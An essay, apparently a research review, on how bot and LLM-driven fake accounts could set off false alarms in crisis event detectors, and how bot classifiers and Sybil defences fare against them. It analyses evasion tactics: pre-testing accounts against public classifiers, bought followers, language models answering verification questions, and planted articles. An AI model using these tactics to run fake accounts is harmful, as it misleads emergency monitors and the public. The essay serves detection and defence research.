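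Version 3 had already added a correction for the rarity of bots. It used Bayes' theorem to combine the evidence about an account with how common bots are, and assumed that 15% of accounts are bots, the upper end of the team's estimate. If an account's score is three times as common among bots as among people, the probability that it is a bot is then (3 × 0.15)/(3 × 0.15 + 0.85), or 35%.

The share of bots to put into this formula varies between bursts, from perhaps one author in ten after a real explosion to nearly all of them when someone has bought the burst. If 90% of the authors are bots, the same score means a 96% probability that the account is a bot. A fixed share of 15% therefore makes the filter too lenient in a fake burst, the only case where it has to work.

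Yang and colleagues advise against a fixed cutoff and suggest comparing the scores of whole groups of accounts. A crisis monitor could compare the accounts posting in a burst with those that usually post about the town. With a dozen accounts in the burst, though, the comparison would be based on very few scores.

### Ten times as many accounts

Even a good filter only raises the price of an attack. Suppose a filter catches 90% of fake accounts. The harbour town's alarm needs 13 posts, so an attacker who wants 13 accounts to get through needs about 130. At the average price for verifying an account on X, the cost rises from $1.30 to $13. In general, an attacker who needs n accounts to get past a filter that catches a share c must buy

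n / (1 − c)

If the filter catches 99% of fake accounts, the attacker needs 1,300 accounts, which cost $130, to get 13 through on average. If it catches 90%, 130 accounts give the attacker only a slightly better than even chance of getting at least 13 through. About 190 accounts, for $19, raise that chance to 95%.

This calculation assumes that each account passes or fails independently. But sellers make accounts in batches with similar names, ages and habits, so a classifier is likely to catch nearly all of a batch or almost none. If it catches them, the attacker has to find a different kind of account rather than buy more of the same. If the classifier is public, as Botometer was, the attacker can test a few accounts first, buy only the kind that passes, and will need few more than the original 13.

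Even 190 fake posts in ten minutes would stand out in a small town if someone looked at them together. A filter that examines and discards accounts one at a time doesn't use that pattern.

### Checking the followers too

Filtering out bot authors also does not remove fake followers or retweets from the counts of the remaining authors. A real person with 10,000 bought followers passes the filter and keeps the full weight. To correct the weight, the detector would have to classify the followers as well.

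Version 4 of Botometer needed an account's 200 latest tweets, and Twitter's limits allowed it to check 43,200 accounts a day, or 30 a minute. It could check 300 authors in a ten-minute window, which is plenty for the harbour town, but checking 10,000 followers would have taken five and a half hours. Botometer's developers also built a lighter version that used only profile data and was about 200 times as fast, so it could have checked the same followers in about two minutes, though less accurately. A monitor could also check accounts that often post about the town in advance, but not a previously unknown witness. Both versions relied on Twitter data that is no longer free.

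### Profile and history instead of text

Language models make it easy to write posts that don't look automated, so Katyal, an independent researcher, tested how well a classifier could detect bots without the text. The data were 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. A random forest using 24 profile and history features, such as account age, followers, posts per day and digits in the name, reached an AUC of 0.977. Another using 12 text features from the biography and one sample post reached 0.830, and a classifier with all the features reached 0.981.

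The comparison favours profiles because the text features were crude. They were counts of things like words, links, hashtags and exclamation marks, and did not capture what the posts meant. The result therefore does not show how well programs that try to recognise machine-written text would perform.

Katyal then simulated an operator who rewrites posts to look more human by removing surplus links, hashtags and mentions and normalising words in capitals. The text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785 on the accounts set aside for this test. In a harsher simulation, which replaced the text features with values typical of people, it dropped to 0.466, worse than guessing. The profile classifier's AUC stayed at 0.981 in both simulations.

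Changing the posts could not have changed that last figure, because none of the 24 features depends on what a post says. A proper test of the profile classifier would change the profiles, for instance by adding bought followers or using older accounts, which Katyal did not do. Neither simulation used a language model, and the accounts date from 2017 and 2018, before operators could run their posts through one.

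Followers are the weak point here, because a thousand of them cost only a few dollars. Katyal's threat model nevertheless treats an account's history, including its ratio of followed accounts to followers, as expensive to fake. Buying 10,000 followers would improve at least three features at once: the number of followers, the followers gained per day and the ratio. If the detector also weights posts by followers, the same purchase would both make the account look more human and make its posts count for more.

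Removing the five features that describe follows lowered the AUC only from 0.981 to 0.975, which suggests that the classifier works almost as well without them. However, some of the remaining features, such as followers gained per day, still used the follower count, so it is unclear how well a classifier with no follower data would do. Account age carried the most weight in the classifier that used all the features. Katyal concedes that operators can buy old accounts, and many of the accounts behind Turkey's fake trends were over a year old when they joined their first attack.

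The human accounts in the data were also unusually prominent. Twitter had verified 46% of them, compared with 1% of the bots. Since late 2022, anyone has been able to pay for a badge on X. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the human accounts had about 9,800 followers and the bots about 175. The witness on the quay, who has 40, is closer to the bots. A classifier trained on these accounts may have partly learned to tell prominent people from obscure ones, in which case it shares the bias it is supposed to correct in the follower and retweet weights.

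Katyal had no second labelled collection to test the classifier on. In *Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks*, Žáček combined similar profile features with text analysis and reached an F1 score of only 55% on the much larger TwiBot-22 benchmark, compared with 91% for Katyal's profile classifier on the 2,432 accounts. Bots are rarer in TwiBot-22, which lowers the F1 score, but the gap is a reason not to expect 0.977 on new accounts.

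### Bots worth keeping

A perfect bot filter would also remove the automatic earthquake and weather feeds that people monitoring crises want to keep. In April 2026 Žáček tried the classifier on live accounts, including @EarthquakesSF, which automatically posts earthquakes near San Francisco. The classifier labelled it human because many people follow it. Žáček counts this as an error, but it is better for people monitoring earthquakes, since a filter using that label would keep the feed.

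The simplest remedy is to exempt a list of known automatic feeds from the filter. But their posts need different treatment from witnesses' posts, because five accounts repeating the same seismometer reading amount to one report.

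## What language models change

Language models make it easier to fake an account wherever a detector or the person on duty judges it by what it writes. They cannot make an account older, and followers already sold for a few dollars per thousand before ChatGPT came out. It is harder to say whether language models help an account win followers and retweets from real people, because most of the evidence comes from operations that were caught.

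### A botnet that used ChatGPT

The operator of the first well-documented ChatGPT botnet accidentally exposed it by posting ChatGPT's stock refusals, which contained the words "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for this phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023. They checked 100 of these accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to human users sharing something ChatGPT had written.

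Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which copied articles from established outlets and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of these sites. Yang and Menczer named these 1,140 accounts the fox8 botnet, after the address of one of the sites. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrencies, and many posted selfies stolen from other people. An earlier collection of bots that used text generators had only 23 accounts, all openly declared as bots.

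Individually, the fox8 accounts looked ordinary. They mixed their own tweets with replies and retweets, and Botometer recognised almost none of them. Their links to one another were unusual. On average, 13.7 other fox8 accounts followed each one, with little variation, whereas real follower counts vary enormously. Fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to have replied to one another as the remaining 7,972 accounts that had posted the phrase.

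Yang and Menczer conclude that coordination would expose the botnet, but they did not run a coordination detector on it. The shared links are weak evidence for this because the researchers used them to select the accounts. The follow network is better evidence because it was not used in the selection. Yang and Menczer also warn that the same approach may not work on other botnets.

### Wording

Before language models, an operator who wanted many posts about one subject could copy a single message or pad a keyword with random words, as the people behind Turkey's fake trends did. Both are easy to recognise. A language model can write 13 different reports of a fire in the harbour town, including one about smoke over the fish market and another with a question about why the bridge is closed. Generating enough posts is not difficult either. Ng and Carley (2025), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media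 Bots Realistic?*, generated about 1,000 tweets every 15 minutes. That rate would produce about 670 in the detector's ten-minute window, about 50 times as many as the alarm needs.

Varied wording mainly helps fake posts fool human readers and get past filters that look for copies. It makes no difference to a detector that counts every post containing "fire" and the name of the town. If a detector groups similar posts, too much variety could even spoil the attack by scattering the posts across separate groups. The operator can avoid this by telling the model to name the same street in every post.

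Without such care, language models write less varied posts than people do. *Are you in a Masquerade? (2023)* examines Chirper, a social network where only AI accounts post. The average similarity among an AI account's posts was 0.453, compared with 0.321 for human accounts and 0.305 for older bots, probably because the AI accounts kept returning to the themes in their profiles. A detector could use this similarity only for accounts that have posted more than once.

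Ng and Carley looked for other differences by simulating an argument about a fictional song contest. They wrote 169 personas by hand and used GPT-4.1 mini to generate more, which produced 45,745 accounts and 77,037 tweets. They compared these with figures from about 200 million real X users.

| Average per post | Simulated accounts | Real bots | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words | 0.003 | 2.88 | 3.10 |
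| Negative words | 0.01 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| First-person pronouns | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hashtags | 1.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The simulated fans showed almost no emotion and used about four times as many hashtags as people do. However, they all came from a single small model run at temperature 0. At that setting the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, which reduces variety. Adding example tweets to the instructions raised the number of positive words to 0.53 and of negative words to 0.58. Both are still far below the human figures, but reading difficulty and abusive language came close to human levels. An operator who tried harder would probably get closer to the human figures. A flat tone is also less suspicious in a report of a fire than in a quarrel between fans.

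The simulated network also differed from real ones in having star-shaped clusters and the same average number of incoming and outgoing links. Ng and Carley had fixed in advance how accounts choose whom to interact with, so these differences reflect their rule more than anything a language model does. An operator could choose another rule.

### Conversation with real users

Replies used to require either a person or a script that sent much the same answer to everyone. About 36% of the fox8 accounts' posts were replies. The operator had probably asked ChatGPT to respond to individual tweets, because 148 of the tweets that exposed the accounts contained a ChatGPT message that it could not do something, such as open a particular tweet.

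Fake accounts seem to have become better at blending in with real users. In the NATO centre's report by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, compares accounts from 2018 to 2023 with accounts from 2024 and 2025. The older accounts posted on their own pages, added hashtags and interacted mostly with one another. The newer ones use fewer hashtags, interact less with one another, and comment under posts by journalists, influencers and public figures, in several languages and in a tone that fits the post.

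Cyabra's example is the online discussion after Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025. It classed 22% of 3,622 profiles as fake, and many of those played down the incident or shifted the blame away from Russia. Its method is proprietary, and the report gives no error rate. The report attributes the new behaviour to AI but does not show which comments a model wrote. The drones were real, so these accounts would have added to a genuine burst of posts instead of setting off a false alarm.

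A comment under a journalist's post reaches the journalist's audience even if the account that wrote it has few followers. A detector that weights posts by the author's followers would give such a comment hardly any weight. Rahimizadeh and Shayegan's detector, which drops tweets that mention another user, would discard it. But a detector that uses reply counts would give the journalist's post more weight with every fake comment.

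Language models' ability to hold a conversation also weakens a check that people can do by hand. Someone on duty who doubts a report of a fire can reply and ask which street it is in. An LLM-driven account can answer within seconds with street names from a map, and one operator can run 13 of these conversations at once. Previously, each would have taken up a person's time.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested how much work it takes to run such an account. They described the posts they wanted in a spreadsheet, ChatGPT wrote the text, another service made pictures of the same invented person, and a commercial tool published everything. After the initial set-up, the system posted on all the platforms they targeted without human help. Ten euros would pay for thousands of images, so an operator can also cheaply meet a request for a photo.

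### Account age and bought followers

A language model cannot backdate an account. Most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old but had posted only about 150 tweets each, and the operator had registered the three websites in February 2023. The accounts had therefore probably been idle for years before the operator bought or hijacked them, though Yang and Menczer do not say how the operator got them. A model can fill an old account with believable posts, but the platform dates each post, so a detector with access to the account's history could find the long gap before them.

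Operators who can wait gain more from language models. A model can write a year of posts about football and the weather for a thousand accounts without supervision. The operator still has to wait the year, but no longer has to pay people to write the posts.

In the harbour town, buying followers was worthwhile only if a believable small account cost more than about $6. Language models make such accounts cheaper, so an attacker has even less reason to buy followers.

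Giving small accounts less weight would have stopped most of the fox8 botnet at first. Its accounts had 74 followers on average, about 14 of them from within the botnet. If a post scores one point for every 2,000 followers, each account adds 0.037 points, and it would take 325 of them to pass the threshold of 12. But the operator had 1,140 accounts, which together would score 42 points. The operator could also have bought 26,000 followers for a handful of accounts, and language models haven't changed the price of followers.

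### Followers and reshares from real people

If LLM-driven accounts could win a real audience, follower and retweet weights would help the operator, because the followers and retweets would be genuine. In the cases OpenAI has published, the fake accounts mostly failed to win one.

In 2024 OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI helps operators write more and translate better but does not solve their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI (2025) described STORM-2035, an operation in which accounts posing as Latinos praised Iran's military power. A typical tweet got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI also found no evidence that a Chinese operation criticising American data centres had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity (*June 2026 Threat Report*, 2026).

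In the most recent case, in October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators had ChatGPT write batches of comments in English and Persian, which received relatively few likes, views or replies. They had more success placing nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. OpenAI found that operations that placed stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts (NPR, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

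The planted articles are a problem for follower weights. If an outlet with two million followers posts a planted story, a detector gives it the full weight of that real audience, even though the operators bought no followers and hijacked no accounts. But pitching articles to editors takes time, so this method suits a long propaganda campaign better than a false report of a fire. Operators who only post comments don't gain an outlet's audience, and weighting by retweets would give comments like the Iranian ones almost no influence unless the operators also bought retweets.

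OpenAI's cases probably give an incomplete picture. The company sees only operators who use its own models, so it would miss someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer. Such reports also omit accounts that nobody recognises as fake, which may be the most successful. OpenAI also has an interest in finding that misuse of its products has little effect. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, leaves open whether AI-assisted campaigns influence public opinion, although AI can make them larger and better.

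Ferrara's study of the 2016 US election gives reason for caution, because people retweeted bots about as often as they retweeted other people, years before ChatGPT. Political comments may also be a poor guide to how people would react to a false emergency. Someone who ignores praise for Iran's army might well pass on a report of a gas leak in their own town. None of OpenAI's cases involved a fake emergency of this kind.

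The flat tone that Ng and Carley found may partly explain the low engagement. Earlier research suggests that people share emotional posts more, and the simulated accounts wrote hardly any. But an operator can change the tone with better instructions, so it is not a lasting obstacle.

### Recognising machine-written posts

A detector that could recognize posts written by a language model could ignore them however many followers their authors had. Yang and Menczer tried two programs on the fox8 accounts. GPTZero gave every tweet a probability close to zero of being machine-written, even those that contained ChatGPT's refusals. A classifier from OpenAI did better when it scored each tweet separately, with an average score of 57.7 out of 100 for the bots and 48.6 for human accounts. With a cutoff of 52.7, it reached an F1 score of 0.84 on a collection that was half bots.

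They then applied the same cutoff to 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, and it flagged 815 (41%). When they manually checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts, only a few looked suspicious. Short tweets caused many of the errors, with "thank you" and "amen" both scoring above 60. OpenAI has since withdrawn the classifier.

Newer detectors are better, mainly because they have learned from more realistic examples. For *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues created examples by imitating real people in Reddit and Telegram conversations in 17 languages. For each user, a language model wrote a short description based on up to ten of their past conversations. Another model then wrote a message in that person's place, at the same point in a discussion and at about the same length. In some cases it also saw the five most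 similar discussions the person had taken part in. The team replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks, which can be signs of machine-written text, unless the person used them.

This produced 263,594 pairs of real and imitated messages. The researchers trained classifiers on one group of users and tested them on another, then on fox8, which was not used in training. The table shows the AUC of a classifier based on the language model mBERT and of Binoculars, an existing method that needs no training examples.

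| Test | Binoculars | Trained mBERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One post, imitated users | 0.665 | 0.961 |
| One post, fox8 | 0.550 | 0.720 |
| Whole account, fox8 | 0.688 | 0.989 |

The trained classifier was much better, but on single fox8 posts its AUC was only 0.72. With 20 posts per account, it rose to about 0.97. Averaging helps because errors on individual posts partly cancel out. If the scores follow a bell curve and the errors are independent,

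AUC for n posts = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one post))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an AUC of 0.72, Φ⁻¹ is 0.58. Multiplying by the square root of 20 gives 2.6, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.995. The real figure is lower because posts by the same account resemble one another, so their errors are not independent. Toretter's formula for earthquake reports also assumed independent errors.

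A detector with a ten-minute window would have to collect the 20 posts beforehand. For an unknown account with a single post about the harbour fire, it could rely only on the weaker result. It could instead average the scores of all 13 posts in the burst. By the same formula, the AUC for telling a fully machine-written burst from a fully human one would be 0.98. The method is untested and this estimate is optimistic, because the detector's errors on 13 posts from one model would also be correlated, and genuine posts in the same burst would reduce the difference in average scores.

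Even a classifier that always recognized machine-written text could flag true reports, because real witnesses may use language models too. A sailor from abroad may use one to translate a report, and a resident may use one to correct their spelling. An event detector that discarded their posts could miss a real fire. In Yang and Menczer's sample, three quarters of the accounts that had posted ChatGPT's stock phrase probably belonged to people.

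In the review *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2026, first published in 2023), Ferrara expected language-based detection methods to struggle with text written by language models, and recommended looking at networks and behaviour across several platforms. Trokhymovych and colleagues argue instead that better analysis of content may give stronger clues, partly because platforms now share less data about accounts. Their results support this for accounts with a long history, but barely for single posts.

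### Laboratory accuracy and real accounts

Researchers cannot easily release convincing bots among real users, so some simulate them. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined 1,907 real Reddit users with 1,000 accounts run by GPT-4o mini. The bots' task was to spread disinformation about two wars and US politics. The researchers made them match real users in features such as how often they posted and how many of their contributions were comments. They then tested existing types of detector on this collection, BotSim-24, and on older ones. The table shows the share of accounts that four of the detectors classified correctly. Cresci-15 is the collection of bought followers from *Fame for sale*.

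| Detector | What it uses | Cresci-15 | TwiBot-20 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Account data | 97.0% | 85.0% | 75.7% |
| Wei and Nguyen | Text | 96.2% | 71.3% | 50.8% |
| RoBERTa classifier | Text and account data | 95.1% | 85.1% | 67.6% |
| BotRGCN | Links between users and other data | 98.5% | 86.8% | 89.9% |

Labelling every account in BotSim-24 as human would be correct 66% of the time. Against that baseline, the two detectors that relied on text learned almost nothing useful. Language models were little better at recognising the accounts from their text. GPT-4 Turbo classified 39% of accounts correctly without examples and 71% with five.

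BotRGCN did much better, but the simulation made its task easier. The human posts came from the past, so the bots could reply to people but no person could reply to a bot. A detector that learns from links can exploit this gap, which would not exist on a live platform. To imitate a live platform, Qiao and colleagues reversed some of the links at random. Performance fell at first and then recovered as they reversed more. They expect such detectors to get worse as real people talk to LLM-driven accounts more often. Because the people in the simulation could not respond to bots, BotSim-24 cannot show whether LLM-driven accounts earn replies or shares from people.

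The highest reported results come from *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its program combines an account's profile data, the order in which it posts, replies and retweets, and estimates of the probability that a machine wrote its tweets. The program classified 98.46% of accounts correctly in the fox8 collection and 97.50% in BotSim-24.

These figures are for accounts from the same collections as the training data. The researchers split each collection at random, so accounts from one operator appeared on both sides. They also ran the program with some of its inputs removed:

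| Data used | Fox8 collection | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.46% | 97.50% |
| Profile only | 98.46% | 99.00% |
| Tweets only | 82.24% | 79.50% |
| Everything except the profile | 92.76% | 78.25% |

The profile alone was as accurate as the whole program on the fox8 collection and more accurate on BotSim-24, so analysing the tweets for signs of machine writing did not improve overall accuracy. In Katyal's test on older bots, profiles also worked better than text.

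Profiles may work so well in the fox8 collection because many of the bots mentioned cryptocurrencies in their descriptions, while the human accounts came from collections that researchers had made years earlier for other purposes. A program can separate the two groups by subject or period without learning anything about language models. These differences may also have helped the classifier of Trokhymovych and colleagues on the same accounts. A botnet that posted about fires in the harbour town would lack these clues.

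Results also vary with the set-up. BotRGCN classified 89.9% of BotSim-24 correctly in the test by Qiao and colleagues, but only between 57% and 69% in three versions tested in the TRACE-Bot paper. That paper also lists 1,000 people and 1,906 bots in BotSim-24, almost exactly the reverse of the original numbers. If the labels were swapped, the accuracy would stay the same, but the reported recall of 99.5% would be the share of people, not bots, correctly identified.

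When bots are rare, a larger share of the accounts a detector flags are human, as with Botometer. TRACE-Bot's reported precision and recall on the fox8 collection imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.8% of human accounts. If it kept these error rates on a live platform where 1% of accounts were LLM-driven, only 36% of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

A more demanding test would use accounts from a later period or a different platform than the training data. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity (2026)* recommends, for example, training on past elections and testing on current discussions, or training on X and testing on Mastodon, because random splits of the data inflate the results. Trokhymovych and colleagues ran a similar test, training on Reddit and Telegram and testing on Twitter, and the AUC for single posts fell from 0.96 to 0.72.

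Even that test was probably too easy by today's standards. The fox8 accounts date from 2023, and Yang and Menczer found them only because their operator was careless. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors that do well on these accounts may struggle with more advanced bots. They also found that text from the larger of their two models was harder to recognise, and far stronger models have come out since.

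### No direct test of a weighted detector

No one appears to have published a test of an engagement-weighted event detector against LLM-driven accounts. A non-exhaustive search of preprints posted since January 2025 returned only papers on bot detection and information integrity.

The existing studies cannot replace such a test. The fox8 accounts promoted websites and did not stage an event. In BotSim-24, people could not respond to the bots, so the bots' posts had no human engagement for a detector to weight. OpenAI reports how much engagement some accounts got, but not how many posts appeared within a few minutes.

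Researchers could test the weighting without deceiving anyone by replaying a recorded stream of posts that contains known events. They could insert false reports written by a language model, from accounts with different ages and follower counts, and compare the false and missed alarms with and without the weights. They would have difficulty deciding how many real people would retweet each false report. The result would depend heavily on this number, and the only roughly comparable published figures are for political comments.

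## Sybil defences based on networks and coordination

A language model can make 13 accounts read like 13 different people, but one operator still controls them all. Some defences therefore assess accounts by their connections to real users, or by whether groups of them repeatedly do the same thing at the same time, rather than by what they write.

### Why one person can pose as many

The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper on peer-to-peer systems, where many computers store data for one another without a central server. Such a system may keep copies of a file on three computers in case one fails or its operator cheats. If a single party runs all three under different names, the extra copies are useless. An event detector that waits for 13 accounts to report a fire also relies on different names belonging to different people.

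Douceur proved that an attacker can always pose as several parties unless a trusted authority checks who is behind each name, or the participants meet conditions that no large system could. Without an authority, the only direct test of whether two names belong to different parties is a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time allowed for one. Someone with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass for 50 participants. If the tests aren't simultaneous, one computer can solve the puzzles in turn and collect any number of names.

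If a newcomer needs five accepted members to vouch for it, an attacker with five accepted accounts can use them to admit as many more as they like. A detector that trusted every account with five trusted followers would have the same flaw.

Social media platforms are central authorities and could check who is behind each account. Most check only a phone number, which SIM farms supply cheaply. An outside organisation that runs a detector cannot check even the phone number, because it sees only public data.

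### Counting friendships with real people

Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) proposed *SybilGuard*, a defence that needs no central authority. An attacker can create any number of accounts and connect them to one another, but each friendship with a real user needs that user's agreement. Researchers call a link between a real user and a fake one an attack edge. If there are few attack edges, cutting them would separate all the fakes from everyone else. Cutting so few links should rarely separate a large group of real users from the rest.

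The defence looks for the bridge with random walks. A walk starts at one account, moves to a randomly chosen friend, then to a random friend of that friend, and so on. If there are n real users and g attack edges, and a walk of l steps starts at a random real user, then

chance of reaching a fake ≤ g × l / n

With a million real users, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, the chance is at most 2%.

SybilGuard has each account fix in advance where a walk goes next, depending on which friend it came from, so two walks that cross the same link in the same direction follow the same path from then on. An account is accepted as real if its path meets the path of the user checking it and it has registered at the meeting point. All paths that leave the fakes through one attack edge merge into a single path among the real users. That path has a limited number of steps, so only a limited number of fakes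 can register along it.

Two years later, *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues) replaced the one long path with many short ones. The table shows its results on a simulated network of a million real users.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted per attack edge | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| How this number grows with n | √n × log n | log n |
| Attack edges needed for fakes to outnumber real users | 500 | nearly 100,000 |

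These figures seem low enough for a vote among a million people, but an alarm in the harbour town needs only 13 posts. At about ten fakes per attack edge, two friendships with real users would let in 20 accounts. Yu and colleagues also proved that no method based on random walks of this kind can reduce the number of fakes per edge below some constant. Even if that constant were one, an attacker would need only 13 friendships.

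### Ranking accounts by trust

*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) presents SybilRank, a method designed for platforms that ranks accounts instead of accepting or rejecting them. The platform gives points to a few accounts that it knows are real. At each step, every account divides its points equally among its friends. After a small number of steps, the platform divides each account's points by its number of friends, ranks the accounts by the result, and looks for fakes at the bottom.

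Suppose A, B, C and D are real accounts, all friends with one another. X, Y and Z are fake accounts, also friends with one another, and D has accepted a friend request from X. The platform gives 108 points to A, and the table shows where the points are after three steps.

| Account | Friends | Points | Points per friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (real, trusted) | 3 | 20 | 6.7 |
| B (real) | 3 | 24 | 8.0 |
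| C (real) | 3 | 24 | 8.0 |
| D (real) | 4 | 28 | 7.0 |
| X (fake) | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Y (fake) | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Z (fake) | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

The fake accounts score much lower because every point that reaches them has to pass through D. The walk must be short, because if the sharing went on long enough, all seven accounts would end up with 5.4 points per friend.

Cao and colleagues tried SybilRank at Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked most likely to be fake deserved suspension. When Tuenti's staff followed up reports from users, only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. The test measured precision among the 200,000 most suspicious accounts, so it does not show how many fakes SybilRank missed.

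### Fakes with real friends

These defences depend on attack edges being rare. Yang, Wilson and colleagues checked this in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), using data from Renren, a Chinese network similar to Facebook with 120 million users. The data covered 667,723 accounts that Renren had banned as fake.

About 80% of these accounts had no friends that were also fake. Most of the others belonged to a single cluster of 63,541 accounts, which had 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 links to other users. The average account in the cluster had about 155 friends outside it and four within it. At ten accepted fakes per attack edge, SybilLimit's bound would allow about 98 million fakes, far more than the cluster contained, so it would give no protection.

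The few links between fakes seem to be accidental. They appeared at random points in each account's history, whereas an attacker who wanted links between fakes to make them look genuine would have created those links first. Software sold for running fake accounts on Renren searched for popular users to befriend, and some of those it found were probably other fakes.

The figures somewhat overstate the separation, because links to fakes that Renren had not yet found were counted as links to real users. The detector that caught about 100,000 of the accounts also looked for accounts whose friends did not know one another, so it probably tended to miss tightly connected groups. But Renren caught the other 560,000 by other means, such as spam filters, and a ratio of 73 to 1 would still be high after a large correction.

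In the small example, suppose X, Y and Z ignore one another and each befriends B, C and D instead. Each fake account now has the same friends as A, so it receives as many points as A at every step. After three steps, the fake accounts and A, the one account the platform trusts, all have 2 points per friend.

Real users can also look like fakes if they are poorly connected to the trusted account. Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar methods and found that they all rank accounts by how well connected they are to the trusted account, which amounts to finding the community around it. A standard algorithm for finding communities worked about as well.

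The researchers then simulated 512 real accounts and 256 fake ones, with 40 links between the two groups. They rearranged the real friendships step by step, without changing how many friends anyone had, until the real accounts formed two halves with only five links between them. The AUC of all four methods fell to nearly 0.5, the level of random guessing. Across eight real networks, AUC tended to be lower where users split more strongly into communities (correlation −0.81).

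This is a serious problem for crisis monitoring, because emergencies are local. If the trusted accounts belong to national newsrooms, residents of a harbour town may have as few links to them as a group of fake accounts. Choosing a trusted account in every town would help residents, but an attacker would then know whose friends to approach. Viswanath and colleagues found that fake accounts could attack such networks very effectively with a few well-chosen links.

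Later defences allow for real users befriending fakes. *Íntegro*, which Boshmaf (2016) describes, predicts which real users are likely to accept a fake's friend request and gives their links less weight. At Tuenti, its precision was up to ten times SybilRank's. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so SybilRank's must have been around 10% or lower in the part of the list where the gap was widest, far below the 90% in the earlier test.

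Platforms can also detect fake accounts by looking at how often users turn down their friend requests. On Renren, people accepted 26% of requests from fakes, compared with 79% of those from normal users. Yang and colleagues combined this acceptance rate with the number of requests sent and how many of an account's friends knew one another. Their rule caught 98.7% of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of normal users. *Friend or Faux* (2020) applies a similar idea to Facebook, where its method, SybilEdge, recognised new fakes with an AUC above 0.9 after only a few requests. Outside detectors cannot copy these methods, since only the platform sees the requests that people ignore.

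### Friendships won by conversation

Most of Renren's fakes won friends by using attractive photos and sending requests to popular people. An LLM-driven account can also talk to someone for a week before sending a friend request. If conversation raised the fakes' acceptance rate from 26% to the 79% of normal users, the same number of requests would win about three times as many friends, and a low acceptance rate would no longer identify fakes. Nobody appears to have measured how much conversation raises the rate.

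The fox8 botnet, which used ChatGPT, resembled the fakes on Renren in that most of its accounts' followers came from outside the botnet. Some of those followers may also have been bots, so this does not prove that ChatGPT helped the accounts attract a human audience. The fake accounts that OpenAI has described mostly failed to attract one.

Attackers can break the assumption without language models. On X a follow needs no agreement, so a fake can follow thousands of real people. Only follows from real people to the fake should count as evidence, but some people follow back out of politeness, and sellers who control real members' accounts can supply follows from them. Yu and colleagues count a hijacked account as fake, which turns all its friendships into attack edges. One hijacked account with 200 real friends could then let in about 2,000 fakes under SybilLimit's bound. Language models mainly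 make the slower route of earning follows cheaper for operators who would rather not buy or steal accounts.

### Scores that can resist Sybils

A follower count does not depend on who the followers are. This makes it a symmetric score, which Traupman describes as one that stays the same if someone relabels the accounts. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric score can resist Sybils, apart from trivial ones such as a score that gives every account the same number.

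Suppose an attacker copies the whole network using fake accounts, with one fake for every real user and the same links between them. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of links, so the fake television channel in the copy gets the same score as the real one.

Follower counts are symmetric, and an attacker can raise one without copying the whole network. A thousand new accounts can follow one false witness and then follow 12 more false witnesses. Raw retweet counts have the same weakness. So does PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages, although it gives more weight to followers who have many followers themselves. The theorem shows only that an attack is possible, so a symmetric score could still be useful if faking it cost a lot, but fake followers are cheap.

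A score can avoid the theorem's limit if it is calculated from a particular trusted account. Maximum flow, for example, treats each link as a pipe that can carry one unit of trust. An account's score is the largest amount that can reach it from the trusted account. If three attack edges connect the real users to the fakes, no fake can score more than three, even if there are a million fakes.

Each fake can still score three. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that maximum flow meets Cheng and Friedman's definition because no Sybil can score higher than the attacker's own account, but the Sybils' combined score can grow without limit. Limiting each account's score is not enough for an engagement-weighted detector, because it adds up the scores of all the posts in a group, and thirteen fakes behind three attack edges would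 contribute 39 points.

A detector can avoid this by measuring the flow to all the posting accounts at once. SumUp, one of the methods Viswanath and colleagues compared, does this for online votes. The 13 fakes would then contribute three points in total, and the attacker would need 13 attack edges to raise an alarm.

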